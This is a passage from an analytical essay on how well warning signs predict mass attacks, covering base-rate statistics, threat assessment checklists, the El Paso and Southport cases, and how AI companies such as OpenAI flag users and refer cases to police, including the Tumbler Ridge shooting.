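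Of the three claims, the one about prior offending applies most easily to AI use. Offenders are versatile, so some of those who steal or harass people offline will probably use AI to do the same, and a few future attackers may be among them. But a criminal record is only about one and a half times as common among mass attackers as among men in general, and there is no obvious reason why a ban for petty fraud would be a stronger sign. Harassment deserves more attention than fraud, because a user who asks for help frightening a former partner is behaving much more like the 73 attackers with a history of domestic violence than a user who writes fake invoices.

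Escalation is the weakest argument for using earlier offences to detect attackers. Minor offenders do not generally go on to commit serious violence, so a company has no good reason to treat a user who commits fraud as someone starting to plan an attack.

Preparation is the behaviour most closely linked to an attack, but it mostly doesn't involve petty misuse. To detect it, a company would look for people researching a target or trying to obtain weapons, and much of that activity is legal and looks ordinary. Fraud would matter mainly when someone was using it to pay for an attack. Some terrorists travelled hundreds of miles to commit a robbery, and they would presumably also think to open a second account.

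No published study appears to have tracked how many people banned from an AI system for fraud or harassment later attacked anyone. Such a study would have to link company accounts to court records, both for banned users and for similar users with no violations. Without the second group for comparison, a finding that most attackers had misused a chatbot would be as hard to interpret as the 64% with criminal histories.

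## Do these signs single out future attackers?

Apart from the arrest surveys, almost every figure so far describes people who went on to attack. Choosing cases this way, which statisticians call "selecting on the outcome", lets researchers estimate a sign's sensitivity (the share of future attackers who show it) but not its false-positive rate (the share of people who will never attack but show it anyway). The Secret Service found that 76% of attackers had alarmed others or made concerning communications, but that figure would be the same whether 1% or 50% of everyone else had done so.

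A sign can appear in every attacker and still not help distinguish attackers from other people. In *Some Warning Behaviors Discriminate Between School Shooters and Other Students of Concern*, Meloy, Hoffmann and colleagues compared nine German school shooters with 31 other students. All nine shooters had leaked their intent, yet leakage was not among the five warning behaviours that distinguished the groups. This is probably because the other students had also come to notice through threatening or worrying communication, as Ahlig, Allwinn and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Perceived Proximal Warning Behaviors in Cases of Severe Targeted Violence*.

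### Hindsight and missing information

Knowing that someone became an attacker also affects what researchers count as a sign. The U.S. Secret Service lists "final acts" by 18 of the 180 attackers it studied, such as selling possessions, transferring a home to relatives and cancelling a cable subscription. Many people cancel cable subscriptions, and researchers recorded this cancellation only because the customer later carried out an attack.

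Ahlig and colleagues tried to remove part of this bias by leaving out diaries and other material that surfaced only after an attack. For 11 attacks at German schools between 1999 and 2013, they counted only behaviour that somebody had noticed at the time. Even so, they dated the first warning behaviour to between 5 and almost 16 years before the attack. One attacker showed his first sign, "fixation", at the age of four. They also counted inaction, so they could record a pupil's failure to react when others attacked him as fixation on an injustice. Many children who never attack a school also fixate on things at four or don't fight back when bullied. Even without the diaries, the researchers knew that every child in the files had gone on to attack a school. Ahlig and colleagues acknowledge the lack of research on warning behaviours in the general population and call for representative studies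 of schools.

Uneven publicity can make results misleading even when a study has a comparison group. *Investigating Root Causes of School Violence* (Freilich, Chermak and Klein, 2024) used public sources to compare 157 teenage school shooters with 157 teenagers who had shot someone elsewhere. It recorded recent trouble with friends or peers for 65% of the school shooters and only 19% of the other shooters. But it had no information on this point for 29% of the school shooters and 78% of the others. Among those it did have information on, the rates were similar, at 91% of the school shooters (102 of 112) and 88% of the others (30 of 34).

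Those percentages are probably too high as well, because reporters seldom mention that a gunman got on well with his classmates. Freilich and colleagues had better information on earlier offences, which did not distinguish the two groups of shooters. More than half of each group had offended before.

### Attackers compared with the public

*The Base Rate Study* (Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) was the first attempt to measure how common the supposed signs of violent extremism are among ordinary people. It surveyed 2,108 adults aged 18 to 50 in Britain, the United States and Western Europe, and compared their answers with data on 125 terrorists who carried out or planned attacks alone between 1990 and 2015.

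People may lie about such things, so the researchers tried an indirect method on two-thirds of the sample. One group saw lists of harmless statements and said how many applied to them, without saying which. Another group saw the same lists with a sensitive statement added to each. The difference between the groups' average answers should give the share of people to whom the sensitive statement applies. But the method gave impossible results, including an estimate that minus 40% of people had interacted with extremists online, so the researchers relied on the 706 people they had asked directly.

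Of those 706, 12.8% said they had expressed a desire to hurt others. About a fifth had looked at an extremist group's propaganda, 10.9% had interacted with extremists online, 7.1% had searched for extremist material and 3.3% had access to a stockpile of weapons. The terrorists were more likely to show each of these signs. But looking at material about earlier lone attackers, or at their manifestos, did not reliably separate the terrorists from the public. That fits poorly with the Secret Service's advice that an unusual interest in past attackers should cause concern, although the survey answers don't distinguish an obsession from casual interest.

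Many of the pressures that people associate with violence, such as money problems, difficult relationships and a lack of respect from others, were more common among the public than among the terrorists. The terrorists stood out because they more often had several of the serious signs at once. On the sensitive questions about a person's current situation, they averaged 1.6 signs, while the public averaged 0.1. Clemmow and colleagues concluded that no single factor could easily distinguish the two groups.

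The comparison is rough because respondents described themselves, whereas researchers pieced together the terrorists' lives from court papers and news reports, which rarely mention a broken promise or an unpaid bill. The respondents also belonged to a paid research panel, more than half were women, and only 2.6% admitted to a criminal conviction. If panel members are better behaved than average, or less candid, the warning signs are more common among the public than the survey suggests.

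### Attackers compared with other worrying people

A threat assessment team usually has to tell future attackers from other people who have also worried somebody, which is harder than telling them from the general public. Researchers made this harder comparison between 63 active shooters and high-risk people, matched by age and gender, whom a federal threat assessment team had assessed. The people the team had assessed seemed more dangerous than the shooters. Their behaviour was more worrying, and others were more likely to have been concerned about their anger. The shooters were more likely to have suffered a humiliating event.

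This is partly because visibly angry people get reported to such a team, while a quieter attacker may escape notice. Still, a team that ranked people by how alarming they seemed could easily have put the shooters near the bottom of its list.

Several researchers have made similar comparisons using the Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol, or TRAP-18, a checklist developed by the psychologist Reid Meloy. It lists eight warning behaviours, including leakage, that Meloy and three colleagues proposed in 2012, and ten longer-term characteristics, such as a personal grievance, an ideology, failure at work and a history of criminal violence. An assessor marks each item as present, absent or unknown. A single warning behaviour warrants active management, which may include interviewing the person and their relatives. A cluster of longer-term characteristics alone warrants only monitoring.

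Meloy designed the checklist for terrorists, but it may also suit other mass attackers. *Disaggregating Lone-actor Grievance-fuelled Violence* (Clemmow, Gill and colleagues, 2020) cites research suggesting that lone terrorists and mass murderers are better understood as one type of offender than as two.

Allely and Wicks, in *The Feasibility and Utility of The Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol (TRAP-18)*, reviewed the research. The three most useful comparisons covered these groups:

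- **North American terrorists:** 33 attackers and 23 people who had raised national security concerns but had not attacked.
- **German Islamists:** 20 people who had attempted or carried out an attack and 60 who had financed terrorism, spread propaganda or left to join a group abroad.
- **American "sovereign citizens"**, who reject the government's authority over them: 30 violent or dangerous cases and 28 non-violent offenders.

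The table shows whether five of the warning behaviours were more or less common in the violent group, and includes the German school shooters for comparison. "Pathway" means researching, planning or preparing an attack, "last resort" means a belief that violence is the only option left, and "energy burst" means a rise in activity related to the target.

| Violent group | Pathway | Last resort | Novel aggression | Energy burst | Leakage |
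|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German school shooters | More | More | More | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| North American terrorists | More | More | No clear difference | More | No clear difference |
| German Islamists | More | More | More | More | No clear difference |
| Sovereign citizens | More | More | Less | Less | More |

Only the results for pathway and last resort were in the same direction every time. The pathway result is close to circular, because nobody can carry out a planned attack without planning it. It's useful to an investigator who can find out whether someone is preparing, but it doesn't show early on who will start preparing.

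Leakage separated the groups only among the sovereign citizens, and there the researchers counted some threats as violent incidents, so part of the difference may result from how they defined violence. The other results don't prove that leakage is useless, because people often come to police attention by saying something alarming, and a comparison group drawn from police files will therefore contain many leakers. In the North American study, direct threats were more common among the people who did not attack.

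Some of the published percentages also need careful reading. Allely and Wicks report that 80% of the North American attackers showed pathway behaviour, compared with 20% of the non-attackers. For last resort they give 79% and 21%, and for energy burst 74% and 26%. The two figures add up to exactly 100% for all six warning behaviours where they give both, which would be very unlikely if the figures described two separate groups. More likely, 80% is the share of people showing pathway behaviour who were attackers, rather than the share of attackers who showed it.

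The German Islamist study gives the clearest measure of accuracy. The checklist correctly flagged 16 of the 20 attackers (80%) and cleared 56 of the 60 others (93%). The raters did not know which group each person belonged to, which reduces hindsight bias. In the sovereign citizen study, the checklist classified 76% of cases correctly, compared with the 52% that would have been correct if everyone had been classified as violent. A Spanish study of 44 psychiatric patients reported perfect prediction of extremist violence, but only two of the patients had committed any.

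All of these studies used cases whose outcome was already known. Meloy, who receives royalties from the checklist, co-wrote six of the 11 empirical studies in the review. The non-attackers are also an imperfect comparison, because the authorities had been managing 13 of the 23 in North America. Some of them might otherwise have attacked, so a few of the "false positives" could have been identified correctly.

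### From a sign to a probability

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a person who shows a sign will attack. In its odds form, the rule is:

**odds after seeing the sign = odds before × likelihood ratio**

The likelihood ratio is the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate. In the German Islamist study, the sensitivity was 80% and the false-positive rate was 6.7% (4 in 60), so the ratio was 12. A quarter of the sample were attackers, which means odds of 1 to 3. Multiplying by 12 gives odds of 4 to 1 among the people the checklist flagged. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who were attackers, was therefore 80%.

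A police unit would not get the same 80%, because far fewer than a quarter of the people it assesses are attackers. Suppose one in 1,000 of them would attack. The checklist's ratio of 12 would raise the odds from 1:999 to 12:999, so only about one flagged person in 84 would be an attacker.

For the general public, the starting probability is much lower. The Secret Service's 180 attackers over five years come to 36 a year in a population of about 330 million, or one person in 9 million. If 12.8% of the public have expressed a desire to hurt others, the likelihood ratio is at most about 8, even if every attacker did so beforehand. Learning that a stranger has said such a thing would therefore raise the chance that he will attack within a year to at most one in 1.2 million.

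### A worked example for a chatbot

An AI company that scans everyone's conversations also has to start from the rate in the general population. The calculation below uses three assumptions:

1. **Base rate.** The chatbot has a billion users, who commit mass attacks at the American rate of one in 9 million a year. That makes about 109 attackers a year. The rate in other countries may be quite different.
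2. **Sensitivity.** The system catches 23% of them. This is the share of the Secret Service's attackers who conveyed something concerning online, and nobody knows whether it holds for chatbots.
3. **False-positive rate.** Over a year, the system wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the users who will never attack. This number is purely illustrative.

The system would find 25 attackers and miss 84. It would also flag about 100,000 other people, so only one flagged user in 4,000 would be an attacker. The flag multiplies the odds that a user is an attacker by 2,300 (its likelihood ratio), but those odds start at only one in 9 million.

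An error rate of one in 10,000 users is also more demanding than it sounds, because the system can make a mistake in every conversation a user has. To meet that rate for users who have 500 conversations a year, it could misread only about one harmless conversation in five million.

Human reviewers could improve the result. If they kept 80% of the true cases and dismissed 99.9% of the false ones, 20 attackers and 100 other people would remain, so about one case in six would be real. The police could feasibly look into that many people. But the result depends heavily on the original false-positive rate, as the next table shows.

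| Users wrongly flagged each year | Real attackers among flagged users | Real attackers after review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 51 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 6 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 400 | 2 in 3 |

None of the comparison studies shows reviewers being nearly that accurate. If the company's reviewers did as well as the raters in the German Islamist study, they would keep the same 20 attackers but also about 6,700 other people, so only one person in 330 would be an attacker. The reviewers' task might well be harder than the raters', because the software would already have removed the obviously harmless conversations. The remaining ones would include violent fiction, angry jokes and research that looked sinister out of context.

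Proving such accuracy would also take far more data than anyone has published. Even if the German raters had made no mistakes about their 60 non-attackers, their true error rate could still have been almost 5%. To show that reviewers wrongly keep no more than one false case in 1,000, a company would need to test them on about 3,000 false cases without a mistake. It would also have to know that none of those people had gone on to attack. To check the 80%, it would need dozens of flagged users who had gone on to attack.

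The numbers are worse for catastrophic actors. If there were one a year among the billion users, and the system and its reviewers performed as before, the system would flag that person about one year in four. It would also flag 100,000 other people every year, so about one flag in 430,000 would be correct. After review, the figure would be about one in 540.

A one-in-540 chance may still be high enough to act on. The mass attacks in the Secret Service study killed about three people each, so a reviewed case with a one-in-six chance of being real amounts to about half an expected death. A one-in-540 chance of at least 1,000 deaths amounts to nearly two. If the first response is only a discreet check, investigating 100 innocent people a year could easily be worthwhile. But this argument relies on the 23% figure, which comes from people who attacked with guns, knives and vehicles, and there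 is no comparable figure for people planning a catastrophe.

### False alarms in practice

Schools have used automatic monitoring for years. Gaggle, an American company, sells software that scans what pupils write on school accounts for signs of violence, self-harm and other problems. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that the software had flagged more than 1,200 incidents in Lawrence, Kansas, over ten months. School officials considered almost two-thirds of them non-issues, and more than 200 were false alarms from homework.

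The officials were judging whether an alert deserved attention, which is a far easier standard to meet than whether a pupil would attack the school. Their much higher rate therefore can't be compared directly with the one in 4,000. An alert about a suicidal pupil, for example, could be correct and have nothing to do with mass violence.

Most reported threats are also false alarms, in the sense that no attack follows. According to Ahlig and colleagues, Texas recorded about four threats per school in 2021–22, which amounts to tens of thousands. The Secret Service counted about 35 mass attacks a year across the whole country, in all kinds of public places. Even if one of these Texan threats had preceded each of those attacks, at most about one threat in 1,000 would have been followed by one. In Berlin, the police registered only 0.02 threats per school in 2019. This 200-fold difference probably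 has a lot to do with what people report and who keeps count, so a false-alarm rate from one place may be a poor guide to another.

Prevent, the British programme for steering people away from terrorism, relies on referrals from teachers, police officers and others. It received 6,922 referrals in England and Wales in the year to March 2024, according to Home Office statistics. Panels accepted 512 of them (7%) for Channel, the programme's specialist support scheme. Referrals rose to 8,778 the following year.

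Many of the other 93% needed some other kind of help, so it would be wrong to call them all false positives. The people a panel accepted would not necessarily have attacked, either. Still, by these figures, the review in the worked example would be unusual. Reviewers who dismissed 99.9% of false cases would have kept about seven harmless people out of nearly 7,000, whereas the panels took on 512 people and can't know how many were ever dangerous.

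### Searching everyone, or managing those already reported

Jeff Jonas, an IBM engineer, and Jim Harper, of the libertarian Cato Institute, set out the statistical objection in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006). They were responding to proposals to search large databases for patterns of behaviour that might suggest terrorism. Banks can detect card fraud this way because their software can learn from enormous numbers of frauds, and because a mistake requires little more than a call to the customer. Terrorist attacks are rare and differ from one another, so they offer no reliable pattern to learn, and a search of the whole population swamps investigators with false leads. Jonas and Harper recommended starting from known suspects and following their connections. They argued that this could have exposed the September 11 hijackers, since the authorities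 were looking for two of them before the attacks.

Threat assessors accept much of this. Allely and Wicks think accurate prediction is probably impossible because targeted violence is so rare. They present TRAP-18 as a way to manage people already noticed for threatening or worrying behaviour.

On this view, someone who reports a colleague has already screened out many people who pose no threat. The team can then speak to the colleague's family, find out whether he owns a gun and revise its judgment as it learns more. A false alarm also does less harm if the response is an offer of help, which may benefit a man in crisis even if he would never have hurt anyone.

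This reply is only partly convincing, because a team still has to choose whom to manage and will sometimes choose wrongly. Under one rule, a single warning behaviour calls for active management. Allely and Wicks themselves call this rule a rudimentary scoring system, which researchers could test. The Texan threats also suggest that attackers can be extremely rare even among people who have alarmed somebody.

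Automatic scanning of every user's conversations is closer to the kind of search that Jonas and Harper opposed. It has an advantage over searching purchase or travel records, because a user who describes a plan to shoot people at a particular place reveals far more than a customer who buys fertiliser. A system that looked only for such statements could have a very low false-positive rate, but it would catch few attackers, since only 16 of the 180 in the Secret Service study had said where they would attack.

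The company's human reviewers are more like threat assessors, but they lack most of an assessor's tools. They can read what the user typed but can't ask his family whether he has been talking like this at home. Brugh and colleagues, whose work Allely and Wicks review, had a similar difficulty when they applied TRAP-18 to 77 lone terrorists using only public information. On average, they had to mark half of the 18 items as unknown.

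Conversations could be more useful as evidence about someone whom another person has already reported. Suppose a relative has reported a man to the police, and one in 1,000 people reported in this way would attack. If a flag on his account had the same likelihood ratio as in the worked example, 2,300, it would raise the chance that he would attack to about 70%. The real figure would almost certainly be lower, because worrying people who never attack are more likely than ordinary users to write things that trigger a flag. If one in 100 of them did so, the ratio would fall to 23 and the chance to about one in 44. That is still about 90 times the one in 4,000 chance that the company would get by scanning everybody.

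## When warnings are noticed, are attacks prevented?

Most mass attackers do something beforehand that calls for an immediate response, and somebody usually reports it. The U.S. Secret Service found that 116 of the 180 attackers it studied (64%) had threatened, harassed or attacked someone, or behaved in some other way that plainly needed such a response. Someone reported the behaviour of 77 of them to the police, an employer, school staff or a parent, but they still carried out their attacks. For the other 39, nobody told anyone in a position to respond.

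| What happened to the warning | Attackers | Share of all 180 |
|---|---|---|
| No known behaviour that called for an immediate response | 64 | 36% |
| Such behaviour, but no report to anyone able to respond | 39 | 22% |
| Such behaviour, and a report to someone able to respond | 77 | 43% |

In these figures, the warnings that failed to prevent an attack had more often been reported than not. The sources may exaggerate the difference, because a call to the police leaves a record, which makes reported warnings easier to find than those a relative kept quiet about. Some of the reports also came years before the attack, when the attacker may not yet have been planning it.

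### What bystanders do

Few people who worry about a future attacker ignore him. Of the 125 attackers who alarmed others, 85 had someone confront them, set limits or try to get them help. For 46, someone took precautions, such as getting a guard dog or sleeping with a weapon to hand. One mother moved out of her home. But for 29, at least one person was alarmed by something as serious as a sexual assault or a request for help building bombs, and took no action that the researchers could find.

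The FBI study of 63 active shooters found a similar mixture of responses to worrying behaviour. In 52 cases (83%) someone spoke to the shooter about it, and in 34 (54%) someone who had noticed it did nothing. Someone told the police in 26 cases (41%) and another authority in 32 (51%). The figures overlap because each shooter had worried several people, who reacted differently.

Family, friends and classmates notice the most, but loyalty, disbelief and fear of what will follow also give them the most reasons to keep quiet. Doing nothing was also often reasonable. The FBI team counted any behaviour that caused more than minimal unease, and a colleague who saw a man quarrel with his supervisor, for example, had little to report.

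*Sharing Information to Stop Mass Shootings* (Schildkraut, Martaindale and Greene-Colozzi, 2026) is the most recent attempt to trace these reports. It draws on more than 154,000 pages of records, mostly from the police and courts. The researchers identified 370 American mass public shootings between 1999 and 2024, each with multiple people killed or injured, and studied the 171 with identifiable warnings. Of the 175 perpetrators, 150 had leaked violent thoughts or intentions, and someone passed the leak on in 66 of those 150 cases (44%). The police heard about 45 of the shooters in this way, and a supervisor or administrator heard about 25.

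When the researchers could identify who had seen or heard the leak, it had reached an average of more than two kinds of people, such as a friend and a co-worker. Each of them may have known only part of what the attacker had revealed. The study covers only completed attacks, so all 45 reports to the police failed to prevent one. It therefore can't show how often such reports succeed.

### Plots that people stopped

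In April 2024, police in Maryland arrested a teenager who had written a document that outlined two school shootings and described a wish to set a record for the number killed. Hagy (2026), in *Fame-Seeking, Fixation, and Leakage*, reports that the teenager had been in hospital because of homicidal thoughts and a preoccupation with school shootings. He told a fellow patient about the document, and the patient told the police.

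In the Secret Service's 2021 study of averted school attacks, 82% of the plots came to light because someone reported a worrying communication. This is good evidence that reporting is the main way people discover school plots. It is much weaker evidence about how many plots reporting stops, because the study covered only plots that were discovered before they became attacks.

Silva and Greene-Colozzi (2024) address part of this problem in *Assessing Leakage-Based Mass Shooting Prevention*. They compared foiled and completed shootings from 2000 to 2019, using only cases with leakage, to find which forms of leakage and which kinds of bystander contributed to prevention. Since everyone in the sample had leaked, a difference between the groups could show which leaks people act on. It could also arise because the foiled plotters were less serious. A boy who tells half his class about a plan is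 easy to catch, and he may also be less likely to carry it out.

Few researchers have made this kind of comparison for mass public shootings, according to *Averting Tragedy*, which is itself one of the exceptions.

Anonymous tip lines are meant for people who are afraid to give their names. Only one of Schildkraut and colleagues' 175 shooters had been reported through a tip line. This is a poor measure of whether tip lines work, since the sample excludes any shooting that a tip prevented. Only a quarter of the shootings were at schools, so school tip lines would have had little relevance to most of them.

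Counting attacks before and after a state introduces a tip line would be fairer, but it would take a very long time. At about 35 mass attacks a year nationally, a state with 2% of the population would have about seven in a decade. If a tip line prevented half of them, the state would have three or four instead, and chance could easily produce a difference of that size. Evaluators can more easily count tips, weapons that police recover and plots that officials believe they have averted. The count of averted plots has the same weakness as the studies of foiled plots.

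### Would the foiled plotters have attacked?

The value of reporting depends heavily on how many foiled plotters would have carried out an attack, which nobody knows. Suppose, as an invented example, that reporting foils 100 plots over some period while 50 others end in attacks. Depending on how many of the 100 would have been carried out, reporting prevented anywhere from none to two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have happened.

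| Share of foiled plotters who would have attacked | Attacks prevented | Share of all would-be attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 67% |
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 17% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 2% |

The historical record would look the same in all three cases. Even the lowest row might justify the effort, since preventing one massacre is worth a great many interviews, but it would not support the claim that most attacks are preventable.

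Researchers can narrow the range by looking at how far each plotter had got. *What We Know About Foiled and Failed Mass School Shootings* (Silva and Greene-Colozzi, 2022) groups together all incidents and plots in which no victim was hurt. This category can include both a gunman who shoots at people in a school but hits no one and a pupil who has a written plan but no weapon. There is little doubt that the gunman intended to attack, but the pupil may have been months from a decision or only writing down a fantasy.

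Police who wait for stronger evidence of intent risk acting too late. Where Schildkraut and colleagues could establish how long the shooters planned, the average was about ten months, which gives bystanders time to speak up and plotters time to change their minds. Practical preparation, such as getting the gun and ammunition, tends to be much quicker, and took a week or less in more than half of the FBI cases where its length was known. Police who wait for a weapon may therefore have only days to act, though stepping in earlier will mean intervening against many people who would never have attacked.

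### El Paso, 2019

On 3 August 2019, a 21-year-old man opened fire in a superstore in El Paso, Texas, killing 23 people and injuring 22. Forty-five days earlier, he had legally bought a semi-automatic rifle and 1,000 rounds of hollow-point ammunition online. His mother called the local police a few days after the purchase.

The Secret Service's account of that call comes from the family's lawyers. The mother was worried about someone of her son's age, maturity and inexperience having such a gun. The officer asked about his emotional state, whether he was suicidal, whether he had made threats and what he wanted the gun for. She said she had no such concerns. The officer told her that her son was entitled to own the rifle, and did not ask for her name or his. The police took no further action because she was not calling out of fear and had not said he was a threat.

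The officer asked sensible questions and got reassuring answers, so this was not a case of police ignoring a warning. A legal gun purchase does little to distinguish attackers from other gun owners, even though 25 of the 63 shooters the FBI studied had legally bought a gun specifically for their attack. Some states let courts temporarily take guns from people who pose an identifiable risk, but the mother had described no such risk.

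The officer's clearest mistake was not taking a name. With one, the police could have visited the son or connected the call to any later report. A visit might have achieved nothing, since he could have given the same answers as his mother. He wrote in a document uploaded before the attack that he wanted to resist what he called an invasion by immigrants. The published account does not suggest that his mother knew about these views, and without them the police knew only that a parent was worried about a young man with a rifle.

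### Southport, 2024

The authorities knew a lot about the 17-year-old who killed three girls at a children's dance class in Southport, England, on 29 July 2024. The Southport Inquiry (2026), a public inquiry chaired by Sir Adrian Fulford, traced his contact with the police, schools, health services and social services in the five years before the attack.

In October 2019, aged 13, he repeatedly took a knife to school, intending to kill or seriously injure someone he thought had bullied him. He moved to The Acorns School, a unit for pupils outside mainstream education, where staff found that he was searching for school shootings and referred him to Prevent. The first referral came after he admitted carrying the knife to stab someone, according to The Political Quarterly, but the police who assessed it recorded no counter-terrorism concern.

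On 11 December 2019 he went back to his old school with weapons, planning to kill a particular pupil. He could not get to that pupil, so he attacked another at random with a hockey stick. Fulford called this a watershed, after which every agency should have concluded that he posed a high risk to others. At 13, he had planned a killing and injured someone while trying to carry it out. Very few children that age have done this, so the objection that most people who show a warning sign are harmless is much weaker here.

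The Acorns School made two more referrals to Prevent by 2021. Officers closed all three without sending the boy to a Channel panel, which could have brought the agencies together. The inquiry found that all three should have gone to a panel, given what the officers ought to have known. It also acknowledged that Prevent, which exists to stop people being drawn into terrorism, was an imperfect fit for someone fascinated by many kinds of violence. *The Prevent Counter-Terrorism Strategy After Southport* points out that assessors had made a similar judgment about the man who committed the Plymouth murders of 2021, who also seemed to have no clear ideology.

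Other agencies also passed the case along. A local police team assumed that Prevent had taken charge once it received the referral. A forensic mental health service closed its file in March 2020 without a structured assessment of the danger he posed to others. Social workers repeatedly moved him down to a voluntary family support service, which kept closing the case. When the inquiry asked who had been responsible for the risk, only the youth justice service accepted even partial responsibility, and only for the year or so he was under a court order. Fulford called this failure to take responsibility the most important conclusion of the inquiry's first phase.

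Some information was not shared or read as the case moved between organisations. The school had a log of one day's internet searches, which would have shown that he was lying when he said he looked only at what other pupils looked at, but no police force received it until after the murders. When he changed schools in March 2022, The Acorns School sent his records to the new school, which did not open them until after the murders.

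That same month, he went missing from home. Police found him on a bus with a knife, and he told them he had wanted to stab someone and had thought about using poison. They treated it as a mental health episode. Several agencies had habitually excused his violence because of his autism, although Fulford stressed that autism should not in general be associated with violence. The inquiry concluded that if the officers had known his history, they would have arrested him and in all probability searched his home. They would then have learned about the seeds he had bought to make ricin, a poison, and the terrorist material on his computer.

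The last chance came in the week before the attack, when his parents discovered that he was collecting deadly weapons and still meant to carry out some kind of attack. They told nobody because they did not want him taken into care or custody. The inquiry found that if they had reported what they knew, he would have been in care or custody on 29 July.

This second counterfactual is stronger than the first. A report that week would have led to serious charges within days of the planned attack, while an arrest in March 2022 would have had to keep him from violence for more than two years. Fulford also knew that the attack had happened, which makes it easier to see five years of incidents as a single pattern. But even without hindsight, people could have opened a school file or noticed that no agency was in charge.

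The government has since tightened Prevent's procedures. Closing a case now requires senior approval, and repeat referrals get closer scrutiny, according to Westminster Brief. The inquiry's second phase will examine how to prevent extreme violence by "violence-fixated individuals", according to Serjeants' Inn, a set of chambers whose barristers represented two police forces at the inquiry.

### Which failures would more data cure?

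A warning can fail because nobody notices it, the people who notice it don't share it, or the people who receive it misjudge it or respond badly. An AI company that monitors conversations would mainly add information, which would help with some of these failures far more than others.

More data helps most with noticing warning signs. The Southport attacker bought three machetes and the ingredients for ricin online, and he twice downloaded an article containing an al-Qaeda training manual. No agency knew of this. The Police Foundation's *The Southport Inquiry* emphasises the lack of online "tripwires" that could have revealed a pattern. In the Secret Service study, failure to notice could explain why at most 64 attackers were not stopped. They had no known behaviour that demanded an immediate response, though some had shown less serious signs.

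His parents already had the decisive information, and giving them more would have changed nothing. A company that saw the same plan could help in such a case because, unlike his parents, it would not be trying to keep him out of custody. This is a real point in favour of monitoring. Of the 136 attackers who had alarmed people or made concerning communications, 56 had shown the behaviour only to relatives, friends and others outside any formal institution. But a company could fill that gap only for attackers who typed their plans into its system, and it could not help when a school fails to open a file it already has.

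Extra information improves a judgment if it bears on the question the assessor is asking. The El Paso officer wanted to know whether the son was dangerous, and a record of him discussing an attack would have answered that. Prevent's officers were asking whether a boy was being drawn into terrorism. Learning of another hundred searches for school shootings might not have changed their answer, since they already knew about some and had discounted them. They needed a different test, or another agency responsible for dealing with non-ideological violence.

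More data helps least when authorities fail to act on a warning, which can happen even when everyone agrees that a person is dangerous. Before the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, the attacker's guardians called the police twice about his guns, and a family friend told the authorities she feared he was "a Columbine in the making". In another of the Secret Service's cases, neighbours repeatedly called the police about a man who shot in their direction and had stabbed one of them. A court order barred him from owning firearms. In November 2017 he shot his wife dead, and the next day he killed four more people and injured 13.

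Intervening can also work only for a time, or make things worse. One man was arrested after his gun went off as his father tried to take it from him. He spent years in prison, which may well have protected his parents, but nine years after the arrest he killed a person and injured three others with a knife in a bar. In another case, a 14-year-old brought a machete and a hatchet to school and told police that he was going to "do Columbine better". The school expelled him, which took him away from teachers who might have noticed what he did next. He spent long periods alone, researching weapons and earlier attacks, and described his plans to an online group before opening fire outside his former elementary school in September 2016.

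## What do AI companies detect, and when do they tell the police?

OpenAI scans ChatGPT conversations for signs of planned violence, and its staff read some of what the software flags. When they find that a user has broken the rules on violence, they usually ban the account and tell nobody else. OpenAI described this process in *Our commitment to community safety* (28 April 2026), eleven weeks after a user it had banned killed eight people in Canada.

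### From flag to referral

The process has five steps:

1. Software looks for possible breaches of the rules. It includes classifiers (programs trained to sort text into categories), reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which recognises copies of known files.
2. Trained reviewers read the flagged material together with the surrounding conversation, and look for patterns in the user's behaviour over time.
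3. The reviewers dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on. With a ban, OpenAI may also close the user's other accounts and try to stop new ones. The user can appeal.
4. A limited number of cases, those with signs of serious real-world harm, get a deeper investigation. Staff rate the risk against structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones.
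5. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others.

OpenAI gave no figures for any of these steps, so outsiders can't work out how many harmless users it flags or how many dangerous ones it misses. It didn't publish the structured criteria either.

A requirement that violence be "imminent" is hard to meet, because few of the attackers in the Secret Service study had revealed when they would strike. OpenAI's reviewers can refer a user to the police even if the user has not mentioned a target, a method or a time, but only if they think violence may be imminent. It is unclear how they judge that without a date.

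OpenAI has made a firmer commitment to notifying the police. According to Mother Jones (2026), its policy in August 2025 was that it "may" refer a case to them if it involved an imminent threat of serious physical harm. By April 2026, OpenAI said without qualification that it notifies the police.

Other companies mostly reserve the right to disclose user information. American law lets a provider hand over a user's messages in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury, but does not require it to. Anthropic's privacy policy allows disclosure if the company decides it is necessary to protect someone's health or safety. Google's policy on government requests gives bomb threats and school shootings as examples of when it may pass on information to save a life. Meta's guidelines for law enforcement allow it to volunteer information when it believes in good faith that someone faces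 an imminent risk of serious injury or death. Users can learn from these terms that a company can call the police, but not how likely it is to notice anything or what would prompt it to call.

More than nine million people use ChatGPT through workplace plans, whose terms generally keep OpenAI from seeing their conversations. The company reserves the right to monitor these accounts for safety, but an industry source told Mother Jones that probably nobody would see it if someone on a work account began to dwell on violence. This gap matters because a threat assessor who had handled half a dozen recent cases involving chatbots said most carried a risk of workplace violence.

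### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's software repeatedly flagged a ChatGPT user who had been describing scenarios of gun violence, according to *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026). A group of employees debated whether to tell the police. The company's leaders decided the case did not meet the threshold of a credible and imminent risk, and OpenAI banned the account.

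The province of British Columbia, which is suing OpenAI, alleges that the review team recommended a referral to the RCMP, Canada's federal police, and that management refused. No court has tested the allegation (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, wrote to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence that the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning" in the shooter's account. Both claims could be true, since employees may have wanted to report a case that fell short of the company's written standard.

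On 10 February 2026 the user, who was 18, shot dead her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. According to The Canadian Press (2026), she then killed five students and a teacher's aide at the secondary school before killing herself.

OpenAI contacted the RCMP two days later. Once the attacker's name was public, its staff discovered that she had used a second account. The company's system for spotting banned users who come back had missed her.

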